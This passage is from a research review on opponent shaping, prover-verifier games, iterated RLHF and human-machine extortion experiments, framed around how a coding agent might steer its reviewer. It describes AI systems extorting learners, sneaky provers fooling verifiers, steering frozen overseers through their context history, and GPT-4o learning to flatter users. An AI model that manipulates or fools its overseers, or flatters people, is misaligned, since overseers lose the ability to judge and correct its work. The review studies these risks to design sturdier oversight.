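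The same explanation applies to LOLA's look-ahead steps. With only a few steps, the imagined naive learner stays close to the real LOLA opponent, so a player learns both to shape and to respond to a shaper. With many steps, the imagined learner drifts away from the real opponent, and only the incentive to shape remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that two such players had low payoffs because each tried to extort the other, while a naive learner trained against one of them ended up cooperating on unfair terms. Looking further ahead therefore made the outcome worse for two LOLA players, because each wrongly assumed that the other was a naive learner.

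COALA-PG agents were also tested in a game where two players collect apples that grow faster if somebody cleans a nearby river. Each player would rather pick apples while the other cleans, and can zap the other to freeze it temporarily. COALA-PG agents trained with a mixture of opponents shared the cleaning more equally and zapped each other less than agents trained by the earlier methods. These agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, but the naive learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by the other methods.

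#### Learners whose weights do not change

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a similar path to cooperation without separate groups of naive learners and shapers. Their agents were sequence models, which choose each action based on the whole history of the game. Such models can learn in context, adapting to an opponent during a game while their weights stay the same. In training, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, with no indication of which kind of opponent it faced.

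In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, these agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told each agent whom it was facing, the agents ended in mutual defection. To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to recognise its opponent's strategy and switch to the best response within a game.
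2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With one training algorithm, the exploiter earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. With the other, it earned about 0.9.
3. They let two agents that had learned extortion train against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then in their weights. With one of the two algorithms, however, some pairs later went back to defection.

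The second step matters for any plan to protect an overseer by freezing it. A language model with fixed weights that reviews code can still adapt to what it has read earlier in a conversation or in a shared file of past reviews. If it does, a coding agent could steer it over the span of that conversation or file. To freeze such an overseer completely, a developer would also have to clear or control the history it sees.

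The experiments also point to a conflict between cooperation and resistance to influence. In Weis and colleagues' account, agents come to cooperate because each can be extorted. An overseer that nobody can influence would not take part in this process, so it would need another way to reward good work, such as a fixed strategy that gives the system its highest reward when it cooperates.

### Rewarding actions that help both players

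Advantage Alignment, the method of Duque and colleagues, dispenses with imagined updates of the opponent. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Let A_t be the player's own advantage in round t and B_t the opponent's. The method replaces A_t in an ordinary learning update with

A_t + βg · (Σ_{k<t} g^(t−k) · A_k) · B_t

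where g is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. The sum measures how well the interaction has gone for the player so far. If it is positive, the player becomes more likely to take actions that benefit the opponent. If it is negative, the player becomes more likely to take actions that hurt the opponent.

Suppose approving a request has an advantage of 0.1 for a reviewer and 1 for the coding agent, and βg is 0.5. If the reviewer's past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage of approval is 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1.1. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is −0.9, and the reviewer learns to approve less often. The method resembles tit-for-tat, which is roughly what the trained agents played in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the sum includes only payoffs the reviewer has observed, so the reviewer would learn to reward an agent whose defects stay hidden.

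Duque and colleagues assume that the opponent maximises its own return and that its preference for actions with higher expected returns takes a particular mathematical form. Under these assumptions, they prove that the shaping term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't push players away from the equilibrium the way LOLA can.

They also tested the method in a negotiation game where two players divide items that are worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. Each player names a number between 0 and 5 for each item. A player who values an item at v and names p receives p · v / max(5, p + q), where q is the other player's number. Suppose there are two items and each player prefers a different one. If both players name 5 for both items, each gets 3.0. If each names 5 for its preferred item and 1 for the other, each gets about 4.33. But if one player then switches to naming 5 for both items,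 it gets 4.67 and the other gets 2.67. Ordinary reinforcement learners asked for everything. Advantage Alignment agents learned to share with each other and did not let a player that always asked for everything exploit them.

The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents strip an area bare. Five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters that picked greedily. On a scale where a random agent scores 0, the best agent from ten Advantage Alignment training runs scored 1.63, and the other methods scored at most 0.94.

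*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years of climate risk. Companies can spend money on reducing emissions, which lowers the risk for all of them. The simulation's original settings produced hardly any conflict between private and common interests, so the researchers created one by making each dollar of mitigation 70 times as effective. Advantage Alignment agents then produced the highest total wealth and spent much less on mitigation than ordinary learners whose investors strongly favoured green companies.

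### Cooperation and resistance are different goals

Most of these researchers wanted self-interested learners to cooperate, and Letcher and colleagues also wanted learning to be stable. Their scores therefore reward joint success, and none of the papers was designed to measure how well a learner resists shaping. Total wealth can rise while one player loses, and two players can cooperate at the expense of someone outside the game. For example, a reviewer and a coding agent might both score well by exchanging quick approvals for tidy-looking code, while the company that employs the reviewer pays for the defects.

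Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues claim "robustness against exploitation" for Advantage Alignment, but they tested agents that had finished training against opponents with fixed policies. A fixed policy such as always defecting is easy to recognise and punish. A shaper trained against Advantage Alignment could cooperate until the agent's record of past advantages was high and then exploit the agent's cooperation, much as M-FOS did with naive learners.

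A direct test would train a new shaper against each defended learner, with as much practice as a shaper gets against an undefended one, and measure what the defended learner earns. Lu and colleagues' runs against LOLA come closest to this. In those runs, LOLA's protection against the best attack in the prisoner's dilemma was negligible.

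## Experiments with trained verifiers, reward models and language-model agents

A verifier is closer to an overseer than the players in the repeated games between learning algorithms were, because its task is to check whether another system's answer is right. Several research groups have trained verifiers and reward models alongside the systems they evaluate. These experiments are the closest tests so far of how the order and frequency of updates affect an overseer.

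### Which order of play gives a sound verifier

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question that it can't solve alone, and a more powerful program, the prover, sends it a message. The verifier earns its reward by answering correctly, and the prover by getting a "yes", even when that is wrong. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined when such a verifier becomes sound and complete. A verifier is sound if it never says "yes" when the answer is "no", whatever the prover sends, and complete if it always says "yes" when the answer is "yes" and the prover sends the right evidence.

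The answer depends on who commits to a strategy first and on when the players see the problem. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders, and the table groups them by result.

| Order | Is a sound and complete verifier an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits first and sees the problem later (two orders) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
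| Both commit at once, then see the problem | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover commits first, then the verifier, then both see the problem | No | No | The prover sends useless messages |
| Verifier sees the problem before committing (four orders) | No | No | The verifier fixes one answer and never learns to check |

A simple game shows why the prover should not lead. The verifier must judge whether a hidden bit is 1, and both values are equally likely. The prover can send "1" only if the bit is 1, "0" only if it is 0, and a blank at any time. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", which is infinite if the verifier is certain of "no". If the prover commits to clear messages, the verifier will be certain of "no" half the time. If it commits to blanks, the verifier can do no better than 50 percent and the prover's average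 loss is only 0.69, so the prover prefers to reveal nothing.

This result depends on the loss function. A prover trained only to raise the average probability of "yes" would achieve an average of one half in either case.

The same game also separates the effect of the verifier's learning speed from that of the prover's foresight. Suppose the prover sends a clear message half the time and a blank otherwise, so that after a blank the verifier gives a 50 percent probability to the bit being 1. If the prover sends "1" slightly more often when the bit is 1, its loss falls at a rate of 0.69 as long as the verifier reads blanks the same way. But a larger share of blanks now comes from a bit of 0, and once the verifier has learned this, it gives a lower probability to 1 after a blank. With that adjustment included, the prover's loss rises at a rate of 0.31.

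Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier learns much faster than the prover, a prover following its ordinary gradient learns to send "1" whenever the bit is 1. A prover that takes the verifier's reaction into account ends up sending only blanks, even when the verifier learns fast. The game with x and y works the same way.

Neither player looked ahead in the experiments. In a version of the hidden-bit task with 16 possible messages, the verifier updated five times for each update by the prover. In another task, the verifier could examine only part of a 10-by-10-pixel image containing a red or a blue plus sign, and the prover's message could direct it to a location. The verifier updated once per step of this game, while the prover updated once at first and up to 15 times if the verifier was doing well. Sound verifiers emerged both when the verifier updated more often and when the prover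 did.

Anil and colleagues tested soundness by freezing each verifier and then attacking it, either by training the prover further or by optimising the messages directly. The verifiers still accepted every true claim. Their precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 in the other. Verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover failed completely under the same attacks. However, the image-task result comes from the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier did best. That verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so freezing it at another point could have produced a weaker one.

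### Retraining the judge on the system's latest output

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. They then froze it and trained a prover against it for several thousand steps. The prover was randomly assigned either a helpful role, which rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or a sneaky role, which rewarded incorrect solutions that convinced it. Both models returned to their starting weights before the next round, and only the verifier's training data changed.

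The researchers measured robustness by training new sneaky provers and counting the steps they needed to fool the verifier. This number generally rose over five rounds. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fifth round.

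The method worked for verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

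They also tested whether people could check the solutions. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one. Their accuracy and speed improved as the helpful prover went through more rounds, but both got worse when a prover had trained only to be correct. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. In a pilot with ten people, the sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot in later rounds, but the participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected this result.

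The reward also mattered. In one variant, a solution that didn't fit the assigned role always got the same low reward. With this reward, helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart by style, and sneaky provers succeeded sooner in round 3 than in round 1. Kirchner and colleagues think the verifier had learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. A human reviewer could similarly learn to trust code because it looks careful.

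In another variant, the researchers gave the prover no role and rewarded it only for the score the verifier gave its solutions. This is close to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system is trained to score well under a reward model. The researchers trained each prover until fewer than 20 percent of its solutions were correct, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. Provers generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds, but the verifiers only sometimes became more robust to other attacks.

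Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated retraining in more detail. Overoptimisation means that a system's score under the reward model keeps rising while the quality of its answers doesn't. Each of their four iterations had the same steps:

1. The current system writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human judges, picks the better answer in each pair.
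3. A much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, trains on these choices.
4. The system, with 410 million parameters, trains for 6,000 steps against the small reward model, which stays fixed.

Overoptimisation tended to shrink from one iteration to the next, and the answers improved as judged by the large model. For most methods the gains faded after three iterations, and a little overoptimisation remained after four with every method tried. Training the reward model on the data from all iterations worked much better than using only the latest data or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the system from its original weights in each iteration was also robust, while systems that built on their earlier training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

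Keeping old data helps a reward model recognise old tricks when the system being trained has no incentive to influence later training. Wolf and colleagues' system earned its reward in each iteration from a fixed reward model, so training didn't reward it for influencing the next iteration. Kirchner and colleagues' provers also had no reason to plan ahead, because each prover's reward ended with its round. In the three-action game, by contrast, the opponent planned for the whole interaction and exploited the learner's long memory.

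Both experiments therefore test whether retraining repairs weaknesses that a system has already found, which it partly does, rather than testing resistance to steering. The source of the labels also helped the judges. The labels came from an answer key in one experiment and from a large reward model that never changed in the other, so the system could influence which answers the judge learned from but not whether those answers were labelled good. A company that retrains its reward model on reviewers' decisions lacks this protection if the reviewers' standards drift.

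### Why the opponent learns faster

Several methods for training language models and game-playing agents deliberately make the player that has to become robust learn slowly while its opponent learns fast.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train a leader, which answers a question, and a follower, which sees the answer and tries to write one that people would prefer. A fixed model of human preferences decides who wins. Suppose there are three possible answers and three groups of people:

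| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 percent | A, then B, then C |
| 35 percent | B, then C, then A |
| 25 percent | C, then A, then B |

Different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no answer beats both others. The leader should pick A, which wins 40 percent of comparisons against the follower's best reply, C. Against the follower's best reply to each, B would win 35 percent and C only 25 percent.

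A follower that learns too slowly gives the leader misleading results. For example, if it still replied to A with B, A would seem to win 65 percent of the time. Pásztor and colleagues argue that the follower can learn quickly because it only has to improve on an answer it has already seen. The leader then gets steadier feedback and can choose answers that still do well against the follower's improved versions. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the follower's answers consistently beat those from ordinary RLHF and from a method that looks for a Nash equilibrium. The follower also improved the answers of models it hadn't trained with.

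Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a similar game to find a preference model's mistakes before a trained system exploits them. They measure how much the predictions of a group of preference models differ. The leader writes an answer meant to cause little disagreement among the models, and the follower sees it and writes an alternative meant to cause as much as possible. People can then label the most disputed comparisons to give the preference models better data.

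The follower learns fast here so that training converges. The leader minimises the disagreement that remains after the follower's best reply, so the follower must be close to that reply when the leader updates. Formenti and colleagues proved that, with suitable step sizes and a penalty for moving away from a reference model, both players converge to a single equilibrium, and their distance from it shrinks at a steady percentage rate. The theorem covers players that store a separate probability for every possible answer, but the language models in the experiments used a neural-network version of the method.

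Those experiments were small and used an artificial judge instead of people. The trained players found more comparisons on which the preference models disagreed strongly and their average prediction was wrong. But Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that all the models may agree on a wrong preference. The search would miss such an error because it looks for disagreement.

In both methods, the preference models stay fixed during the game. The fast learner is a critic of the leader's answers, and its success doesn't show that an overseer should learn fast.

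#### Preparing for the worst opponent

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to an agent, called the victim, that has to withstand an attacker controlling another agent in the same environment. Earlier attackers of this kind had beaten leading game-playing agents after less than 3 percent of the training steps those agents had needed. Retraining the victim against one such attacker can leave it weaker against others. If both sides train at similar speeds, training may never settle, because each keeps adapting to the other's latest strategy.

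Liu and colleagues instead judge a victim by its payoff against the worst possible attacker. A fast-learning attacker stays close to this worst case, so a slow-learning victim improves against it rather than against one particular opponent. They prove that this training converges to the most robust victim policy in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially. The proof doesn't require the payoffs to have a shape that guarantees a single peak. In a simplified form of poker and in Robosumo, where simulated robots wrestle, the method was more stable and produced victims that were harder to exploit than several standard methods did, including training at equal speeds.

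The method assumes a zero-sum game, but most trained systems are optimized for their own score, and preparing for a purely hostile system can lower the overseer's payoff. In the game with x and y, the worst system for the overseer picks x = 1, which gives the overseer −y². The overseer's most robust choice is therefore y = 0, which guarantees a payoff of zero. With that choice, it also gets zero from a system that doesn't steer, instead of the 1/9 it could have had.

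Liu and colleagues can relax this assumption with an attack budget, the probability that the attacker controls the other agent at each step. Suppose a system normally picks x = 1/3, but a hostile one takes control 10 percent of the time and picks x = 1. The average x is then 0.4, and the overseer's best choice is y = 0.3. This still gives the overseer 0.110 when there is no attack, almost the full Nash payoff. But someone has to choose the budget, and a system that steers for its own benefit doesn't behave like an attacker that occasionally takes control to do harm.

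A small budget also guarantees less over a long horizon. Liu and colleagues proved that if payoffs per step lie between 0 and 1, an attack with budget b changes the victim's total discounted payoff by at most 2b/(1 − g)², where g is the discount factor. With b = 0.01 and g = 0.9, this limit is 2, and the largest possible total payoff is 10. At g = 0.99 the limit is 200, but the total payoff can't exceed 100, so the limit no longer restricts the damage.

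### A faster evaluator or a slower AI

Two proposals try to give the overseer a speed advantage directly. One, an oversight league, would train an evaluator and an agent against each other while keeping the evaluator slightly ahead at all times. It assumes that a sufficiently capable agent can fool any fixed evaluator, and that even a brief lead for the agent could become permanent. Both players would train against current and past versions of each other. Only the evaluator would also train against predicted future versions of the agent, to avoid updates that the agent could easily counter. The evaluator would also get extra training, for example on artificial cases designed to score higher than they deserve.

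Parts of this plan have some support. Training on the work of earlier provers made Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers more robust, and an update that looks ahead through the agent's updates is shaping-aware. But the plan as a whole was proposed without experiments, and it treats capability as a single scale on which one player is ahead. An evaluator could be better than the agent at finding bugs but worse at recognising misleading explanations.

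The plan also treats the game as zero-sum. If the players' interests partly overlap, an evaluator that reacts quickly may be easier to lead, though it would still benefit from being better at finding defects.

The opposite proposal, often called slow substrates, is to run a powerful AI on slower hardware so that weaker overseers have time to check its work. In an early test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model, played the strategy game StarCraft II by reading descriptions of the game and choosing its actions in text while the game continued in real time. The model normally took about six seconds to decide. The test added a delay to each decision and counted the model's wins in ten games against the game's weakest built-in opponent.

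| Added delay per decision | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 6 seconds | 10 |
| 12 seconds | 9 |
| 18 seconds | 7 |
| 25 seconds | 2 |
| 31 seconds | 0 |

The model often still chose sensible actions, but the situation had changed by the time they took effect. When the game waited for each decision, earlier players using the same model had won about half their games against a much stronger built-in opponent. In real time, the model won none, even without an added delay.

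The test has serious flaws as evidence about oversight. The model was not trained to play slowly, and a slow player with that training might rely on automatic defences and long-term planning instead of quick reactions. The results therefore probably exaggerate how much a delay weakens a capable system, which is a dangerous error in a safety test. Delays measured in seconds are also hard to transfer to other settings, so the ratio of the two players' numbers of actions would be more useful. Finally, the opponent was a simple program that had to win a battle, whereas an overseer has to judge whether work is good.

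The test also slowed the model's thinking rather than its learning, since its weights never changed. The theorems about learning speed depend on the number of updates per round, not on how long a round takes. If a coding agent takes an hour instead of a minute to write each pull request, and the reviewer's standard still shifts after every request, the agent can steer the reviewer in the same number of requests as before. The reviewer would have more time for each request, which could reduce misjudgements, and the steering would take longer, which would give someone a better chance of noticing it.

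The two kinds of speed are harder to separate in systems that learn in context, because slower hardware also makes these systems adapt more slowly in clock time, though adapting may still take the same number of exchanges.

### A deployed model that learned to flatter

User feedback has already distorted the training of at least one widely used model. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so training reinforced such answers.

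OpenAI's usual tests hadn't caught the problem. Automated evaluations and trials with a small share of users both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured flattery.

In this episode, training made the model drift towards what users rewarded. The drift is not evidence of intent, because it requires no plan on the model's part. OpenAI's account also does not establish that flattery changed the users' standards, so the model may only have adapted to a weakness that was in the ratings from the start.

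## Evidence from people and markets

The ratings that made GPT-4o more flattering came from people, as do many of the judgements that developers train on. Unlike simulated learners, people don't follow a known update rule, so the theorems about leading and following may not apply to them. Laboratory games between people and programs test this directly. Markets offer cases with real money at stake, but researchers have much less control over other factors.

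### People playing against faster and slower machines

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with 20 people each, all recruited online. (The journal Scientific Reports published a version in 2025.) Each participant moved a cursor to choose a number h, while a program chose a number m that the participant couldn't see. The height of a bar on the screen showed the participant's current cost, and the instructions were to keep the bar as small as possible. The two costs were

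person: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine: m²/2 + h² − hm

The machine's best response to any h is m = h. The person's best response to a fixed m is h = m/3 − 2/15. Both hold only at h = m = −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. If the person leads, the machine will match whatever h the person picks, so the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The formulas give these costs for the four outcomes that matter in the experiments.

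| Outcome | h, m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly predicts how the other reacts | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine followed its own gradient during each 40-second trial, closing a fraction α of the gap between m and h at every update. Chasnov and colleagues used seven values of α from 0 to 1, each twice, in random order. With α = 0 the machine stayed at its Nash choice of −0.2, and with α = 1 it matched the person at once. As the machine got faster, people moved from the Nash equilibrium to the outcome in which they lead. Their choices were statistically indistinguishable from −0.2 against the fixed machine and from 0.2 against the fastest one.

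This agrees with the theorem that the slower player leads, and according to the formulas, leading cuts the person's cost by 44 percent. But Chasnov and colleagues point out that two players who both follow their ordinary gradients would stay at −0.2 at any speed, so people must have been doing something else. They saw only their current cost, so the natural way to improve was by trial and error, moving the cursor and watching the bar. If the machine updated 60 times a second, the rate at which the experiment recorded data, then at α = 0.003 it took more than five seconds to make two thirds of its adjustment to a new cursor position. Someone who tried a position for a second or two therefore saw mostly the immediate effect. At α = 1 the bar already included the machine's reaction, and the same trial and error led to 0.2.

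Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation further in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*. They repeated the experiment with two-dimensional choices for the person, the machine or both, with 30 people in each version, and found the same shift. They also reproduced it in a simulation where the simulated person compares two nearby choices after the machine has adapted to each for ten steps. For another 30 people, they added a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, showing the cost of nearby choices if the machine stayed where it was. This is the information a naive learner uses, and displaying it moved people's choices back towards the Nash equilibrium.

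The new display may not be the only cause. The researchers recorded 24 samples a second with it and 60 with the old one. If the machine updated once per sample, it also reacted more slowly in real time, which would shift people's behaviour in the same direction. The result still matters for how a company informs its reviewers. A dashboard that estimates how many more defects a stricter check would have caught in last month's code holds the coding agent's behaviour fixed, just as the dots did. A reviewer who relied on it would overlook any improvement in the agent's code that a stricter check would bring about.

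The machine did best at an intermediate learning rate. At α = 0.01, people in the 2024 experiment stopped about halfway between the two equilibria, and the machine's cost was close to its minimum. The researchers had placed the machine's optimum roughly there, so this result reflects how they designed the game. Still, a developer who tuned the machine's learning rate to lower its cost would have steered people without intending to.

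### A machine that learns between trials

In the other two experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine reacted instantly within each 20-second trial, following a rule of the form m = Lh that started with L = 1. It changed the rule ten times, only between pairs of trials.

In the second experiment, the machine modeled the person. In one trial of each pair, it added a small constant to its rule and measured how much the person's choice moved for each unit that its own choice moved. It then adopted the rule that would be best if people always reacted that way. By the last pair, both sides' reactions were statistically indistinguishable from those at the point where each predicts the other correctly, though their choices still differed slightly from those predicted for that point. This helped the person and hurt the machine, whose cost at that point is more than double its starting cost.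 The machine had treated the person's reaction as fixed, but people reacted more strongly once its rule changed, and it had to adapt again.

In the third experiment, the machine used slightly different values of L in the two trials of each pair, compared its own costs, and changed L in the direction that lowered them. It did this without modeling the person. The formulas give the effect on a person who always finds the lowest bar available.

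| Machine's rule | Person picks h | Machine plays m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = h | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| m = 0.8h | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| m = 5h/11 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

After ten pairs, the machine's cost was statistically indistinguishable from its minimum of zero. People had responded well to each rule they faced, which led them to the outcome that was best for the machine. The machine used only their choices and never learned their cost function. Chasnov and colleagues got the same result when the machine started out not reacting, when they moved its optimum to other points on a nine-point grid, and when they replaced both cost formulas with quite different ones.

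Within a trial, the person learned more slowly than the machine and had the leader's advantage. This didn't protect them, because the machine was also learning which rule to use over a longer timescale. It kept each rule fixed while the person adapted, compared the results, and only then changed the rule. A reviewer who updates slowly within a project could lose the leader's advantage in the same way to a coding agent whose developer retrains it between projects.

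The machine's steering raised the person's cost by 20 percent from the start of the experiment, but the cost remained a third below the Nash cost of 0.144, the baseline for judging whether a defence has failed. People lost a quarter of what they had gained by leading. The loss could be larger or smaller in a game with a different optimum for the machine.

The same method can also work in the person's favour. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), person and machine shared a cost function that only the person could see. The machine first held its choice fixed and recorded where the person settled. In the next trial it let its choice move with the person's, so that the person could pull both towards a lower cost, and it took the point they reached as its new estimate of the optimum. In theory, the remaining error in the machine's choice halves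 with each pair of trials after the first. The estimates converged for 80 people who started from eight different points, and for three further groups of 20 who played versions with more dimensions. The harm in the earlier experiment therefore came from the cost that the machine was lowering, since probing people between trials isn't harmful in itself.

All of these participants had an easier task than an overseer, because the display showed them their true cost many times a second and they never had to judge whether something was good. They also had little reason to resist. Those in the 2023 study received a flat $2 for 10 to 14 minutes, regardless of the bar's size, and couldn't see that anyone was gaining at their expense.

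### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An overseer can use reaction rules too. In the game with x and y, suppose the overseer can see x first and has bound itself to the rule y = 3x. The system's payoff is then x(1 − 4x), so its best choice is x = 1/8. The overseer plays 3/8 and gets 3/16, compared with 1/8 from leading with a fixed number. The system gets 1/16. Because both payoffs share the factor 1 − x − y, the overseer gets exactly three times the system's payoff under this rule, whatever the system does.

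Press and Dyson's extortion strategies enforce such a relationship in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though neither player sees the other's move in advance. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that the player needs to remember only the outcome of the previous round. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The usual values, as *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* notes, are 5, 3, 1 and 0. An extortioner with factor χ keeps the long-run averages on the line

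extortioner's average − P = χ · (opponent's average − P)

For χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 9/13 after both players cooperated, with probability 7/13 after it defected and the opponent cooperated, and never after the opponent defected. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extortioner's long-run share of cooperation q satisfies q = (9/13)q + (7/13)(1 − q), so q = 7/11. The opponent gets 3 when the extortioner cooperates and 0 when it defects, an average of 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 3.73.

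| Opponent cooperates | Opponent gets | Extortioner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In half the rounds, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

An opponent who cares only about its own payoff should therefore give in completely, although mutual cooperation would have given each player 3. In the simulations with learning algorithms, the shapers found such strategies by trial and error, and their opponents mostly gave in.

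#### How people respond

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 first-year biology students each play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. Sixteen students faced the extortionate strategy described above, 14 faced a milder extortioner with a factor of 1.5, and 30 faced "generous" programs, which also tie the two payoffs together but never earn more than the other player in the long run. Against either kind of program, a student would have earned most by cooperating every time.

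The students cooperated in 67.7 percent of rounds with the generous programs but in 34.2 percent with the extortioners. The gap grew over time. By the last ten rounds, cooperation had reached 76 percent with the generous programs and about 40 percent with the extortioners, and a third of the students facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all.

The extortioners still earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs did. The strong extortioner averaged 0.19 euros per round and the strongly generous program 0.24. Students averaged about 0.13 euros per round against the strong extortioner and 0.28 against the strongly generous program, excluding the fee for showing up. A student who cooperated 10 percent less with the strong extortioner lost 0.011 euros per round and cost the extortioner 0.029.

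The students may have held back partly because they hadn't worked out in 60 rounds that cooperating would earn them more, but Hilbe and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation. The generous programs were equally complicated and gave similar incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with them. More than half the students also said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalysed data from an experiment of this design and also casts doubt on whether selfish learning can fully explain how people adapt. A shaper trained only on naive learners may therefore earn less against real people than its training scores suggest.

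Other experiments make this protection look fragile. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played longer games and knew that they were playing a computer. Once they had learned, they cooperated with extortioners about as much as with generous programs, and more than half of the extortioners ended up with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given. Because both differences were introduced together, it's hard to say which mattered more, but both make the experiment more like code review, where reviewers know that the coding agent is a program and may work with it for months.

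The balance of power also matters. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave one player in each group a stronger position than the others. Thirteen of the 29 favoured players in the main condition became extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1. When the favoured player didn't extort, both the favoured player and their partners averaged 22.1 cents. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that punishment stops working when the more competitive player earns a bonus. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, observed that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

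In an oversight relationship, the developer usually has the stronger position because it can replace the system, but this helps only if somebody notices the extortion. Hilbe and colleagues remark that no single move reveals an extortioner, because extortioners look like cooperative players with a slight bias in their own favour.

#### Strategies that do not give way

The students only lost by refusing, because the program's strategy was fixed. But refusing can help against an extortioner that learns. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, which make a fair split the extortioner's best choice.

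The strongly generous strategy from the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues shows how this works. Suppose the person plays it instead of the program. It keeps the person's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 at three times the other player's shortfall:

3 − person's average = 3 · (3 − extortioner's average)

The extortioner's strategy also enforces its own line, so the averages must lie where the two lines cross. Solving the two equations gives the extortioner an average of 1 + 4χ/(3χ − 1), which falls as χ rises. The table compares this with the case of a person who always cooperates.

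| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner gets from a full cooperator | Full cooperator gets | Extortioner gets from an unbending player | Unbending player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

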